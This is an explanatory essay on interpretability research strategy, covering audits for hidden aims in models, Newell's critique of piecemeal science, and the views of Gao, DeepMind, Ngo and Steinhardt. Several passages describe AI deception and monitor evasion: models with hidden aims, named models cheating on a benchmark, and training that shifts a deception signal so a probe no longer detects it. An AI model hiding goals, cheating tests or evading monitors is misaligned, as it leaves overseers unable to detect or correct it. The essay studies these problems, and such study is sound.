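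Targeted questions can miss a hidden aim, and seeking a full explanation can't yet solve that problem. For now, developers can only lower their estimate of the chance that a model has one. Suppose they put that chance at 10%, and an audit would find an existing hidden aim 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit would lower the chance to about 2%. A second clean audit would lower it to below 0.5% if it were independent of the first, but would help much less if both relied on the same tool and had the same blind spot.

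### Twenty questions

Researchers could also answer hundreds of questions correctly and still not understand how models work. Allen Newell made this complaint about psychology in his 1973 paper *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*. He had been asked to comment on the papers at a symposium, and he thought they were excellent. He said that half of him was delighted with the field's progress, but the other half couldn't see how the papers would ever fit together.

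Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as people's ability to recognise small numbers of objects without counting. He also listed 24 either-or questions that guided their experiments, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. In his view, these questions became less clear with more research, until psychologists got tired of them and moved on. He asked his audience to imagine another thirty years of such research, with a hundred more phenomena and forty more either-or questions, and doubted that psychology would be a mature science by then.

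He thought one cause was that people can do the same task in different ways. He urged experimenters to find out which method each person was using and never to average results across methods. Suppose ten people each learn a rule suddenly, one on the first attempt, one on the second, and so on. Their average score rises by ten points per attempt, which wrongly suggests that each person learned gradually.

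The warning applies equally to language models. If Claude 3.5 Haiku plans only some of its rhymes, an average over all its poems might describe a mechanism it never uses. The mixed results on planning at the line break suggest that different models may also use different methods.

Newell proposed three ways forward, which researchers could combine:

- They could build complete models of how people do a task, detailed enough to carry it out. A flow diagram isn't enough, because it leaves out what decides which step comes next.
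- They could choose one complex task, such as chess, and study all of it. He admired a thesis on mental multiplication, in which Donald Dansereau predicted how long people would take over problems like 17 × 638. Dansereau measured the time for each basic step in separate small experiments instead of adjusting the model to fit the results.
- They could build one program that performs many different experimental tasks.

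Newell spent much of his later career on the last of these. He developed a general system called SOAR and presented it as a unified theory of cognition, according to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015).

Some targeted studies of language models already resemble Newell's first proposal. For example, the hybrid that Venhoff and colleagues built could solve maths problems, so they could measure how much of the reasoning model's advantage their account did not explain.

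Interpretability researchers also have an advantage over Newell's psychologists because they can rerun and inspect the system they study. This makes it easier to find out which method the model used, but it doesn't make researchers connect their results. An investigation into one incident may not need to contribute to a theory, since a developer can act on the answer anyway. A field that wants to explain models in general does need a theory. Without one, its results could remain unconnected, which was Newell's complaint about psychology.

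### Findings that expire

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models and wants knowledge that will still apply to it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares safety methods that work for unknown reasons to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. Nobody knows when such a fix will stop working. Developers who understand why a method works have a better chance of seeing that it is about to fail.

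The evidence so far suggests that answers to targeted questions can quickly become outdated. For example, a line about a benchmark that peralice added had little effect on Fable 5.1's cheating but a large effect on Fable 5.2's. Google DeepMind thinks the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to today's language models. It adds that nobody knows which basic findings will carry over to a different kind of system either, and that much existing interpretability research doesn't transfer well. For the same reason, it expects most targeted studies to be more valuable for testing methods than for their findings about one model.

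Training can also make a tool fail. Suppose a probe reads the first of two numbers in a model's activations and raises an alarm when that number exceeds 2. Deceptive answers average (3, 1) and honest ones average (1, 1). If a developer penalises the model whenever the probe raises an alarm, training can make the model more honest, or it can move the signal of deception to the second number, so that deceptive answers average (1, 3). Either change avoids the penalty, and the probe's reading doesn't show which one occurred.

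A reader of Gao's essay argues that this limits every approach that finds a signal and then optimises against it. Developers can slow the problem by using the signal only to compare finished models and choose between training methods, instead of training against it directly. The reader thinks full understanding might hold up better, because it would show developers what had gone wrong and let them fix the cause. That is plausible, but further training changes the model, so developers would have to keep updating their explanation too.

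The chain of thought is the easiest source of hypotheses, but it is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A month earlier, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Investigators can still edit prompts and rerun a model from chosen points, but they may have to test many more hypotheses if the model no longer writes anything that suggests where to start.

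### Should anyone still seek full understanding?

Gao argues for full understanding mainly because it would make it much easier to find out what is going on, especially when competing explanations predict the same behaviour. Programmers sometimes look for a bug by making the program print a few values as it runs. Each attempt reveals a little, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger lets them stop the program and inspect everything, and they often discover that they had made several wrong assumptions. A targeted question can't easily correct an assumption built into it.

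The debugger analogy has a weakness, because a debugger helps most when people can read the program. Researchers can already inspect every number in a language model, but the hard part of Gao's project is finding out what those numbers mean.

Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding without defining it precisely, much as developers have made models more capable without agreeing on what general intelligence is. They can measure how much worse a model performs when predictions from written descriptions replace its real activations, and test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao sees the weight-sparse models as a step towards full understanding, and hopes researchers could learn from an interpretable GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies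 the attempt.

One commenter replied that no person could hold a full explanation in mind, because the world is very detailed and AI models absorb much of that detail. Gao could answer that a person need only look up the parts relevant to a question, but that person might miss hidden structure elsewhere in the model, a problem the same commenter raised. If researchers accept a good but uncertain answer instead, the commenter doesn't see why they should call the approach ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wants people to pursue most of the research Gao describes, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different AI systems. The two disagree mostly about whether complete understanding is a sensible goal to announce.

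Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticized Google DeepMind's change of direction for a different reason. Ngo argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that asking researchers to explain in advance how their work will help steers them away from such discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had thought of them. Ngo also worried that much of the AI safety field now aims only for small reductions in risk, and that newcomers may never learn that people once hoped for a deep theory of intelligence. Ngo considered DeepMind's approach more principled than much of the other work the criticism covered.

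The DeepMind team anticipated part of this. It accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but thinks curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. The team also thinks it is harder to recognize a great idea than to persist with one, so it presents its two-week limit as a point for researchers to check progress and decide whether to continue.

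Other readers doubted that curiosity is a safe guide. One pointed out that it had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries safety researchers. Another thought that most progress comes from modest improvements. Newton and Darwin are also weak evidence by themselves, because nobody remembers the curious people whose work led nowhere. But Ngo's point could hold even if most curious researchers fail. If one deep theory would be worth more than hundreds of small improvements, a field that funds only projects with a clear use could lose a great deal.

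In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce proposes a third approach, in which researchers train an AI assistant to understand another model. Steinhardt agrees with DeepMind that researchers should test their work against a model's behaviour, but thinks DeepMind's approach gives too little weight to how a network builds complex computations out of simpler ones. Full reverse engineering accounts for that structure, but it seems very indirect and perhaps impossible to Steinhardt.

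The assistant would train on a task that it can do well only by learning about the model's internal structure. It might predict what happens when researchers change certain activations, or find neurons whose removal triggers a chosen behaviour. Researchers can generate huge numbers of such examples, so the assistant could become much better at this than any person. They would also design the assistant so that people can access what it has learned. Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoders, for example, make the assistant answer from a short list of concepts that people can inspect. Steinhardt also suggests rewarding an assistant when its answers help people make correct predictions about the model.

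An AI assistant that held the detail of a full explanation and answered people's targeted questions would deal with the complaint that nobody can hold it all in mind. It might also meet Newell's demand for one system that covers many tasks. But people would have to decide when to trust the assistant. They can test many of its claims by experiment, such as a prediction that removing certain neurons will stop a model from refusing a request, but they can't use the same kind of test for its claim that a model has no hidden aim. The assistant would also get little practice with such claims in training unless researchers already had models whose aims they knew.
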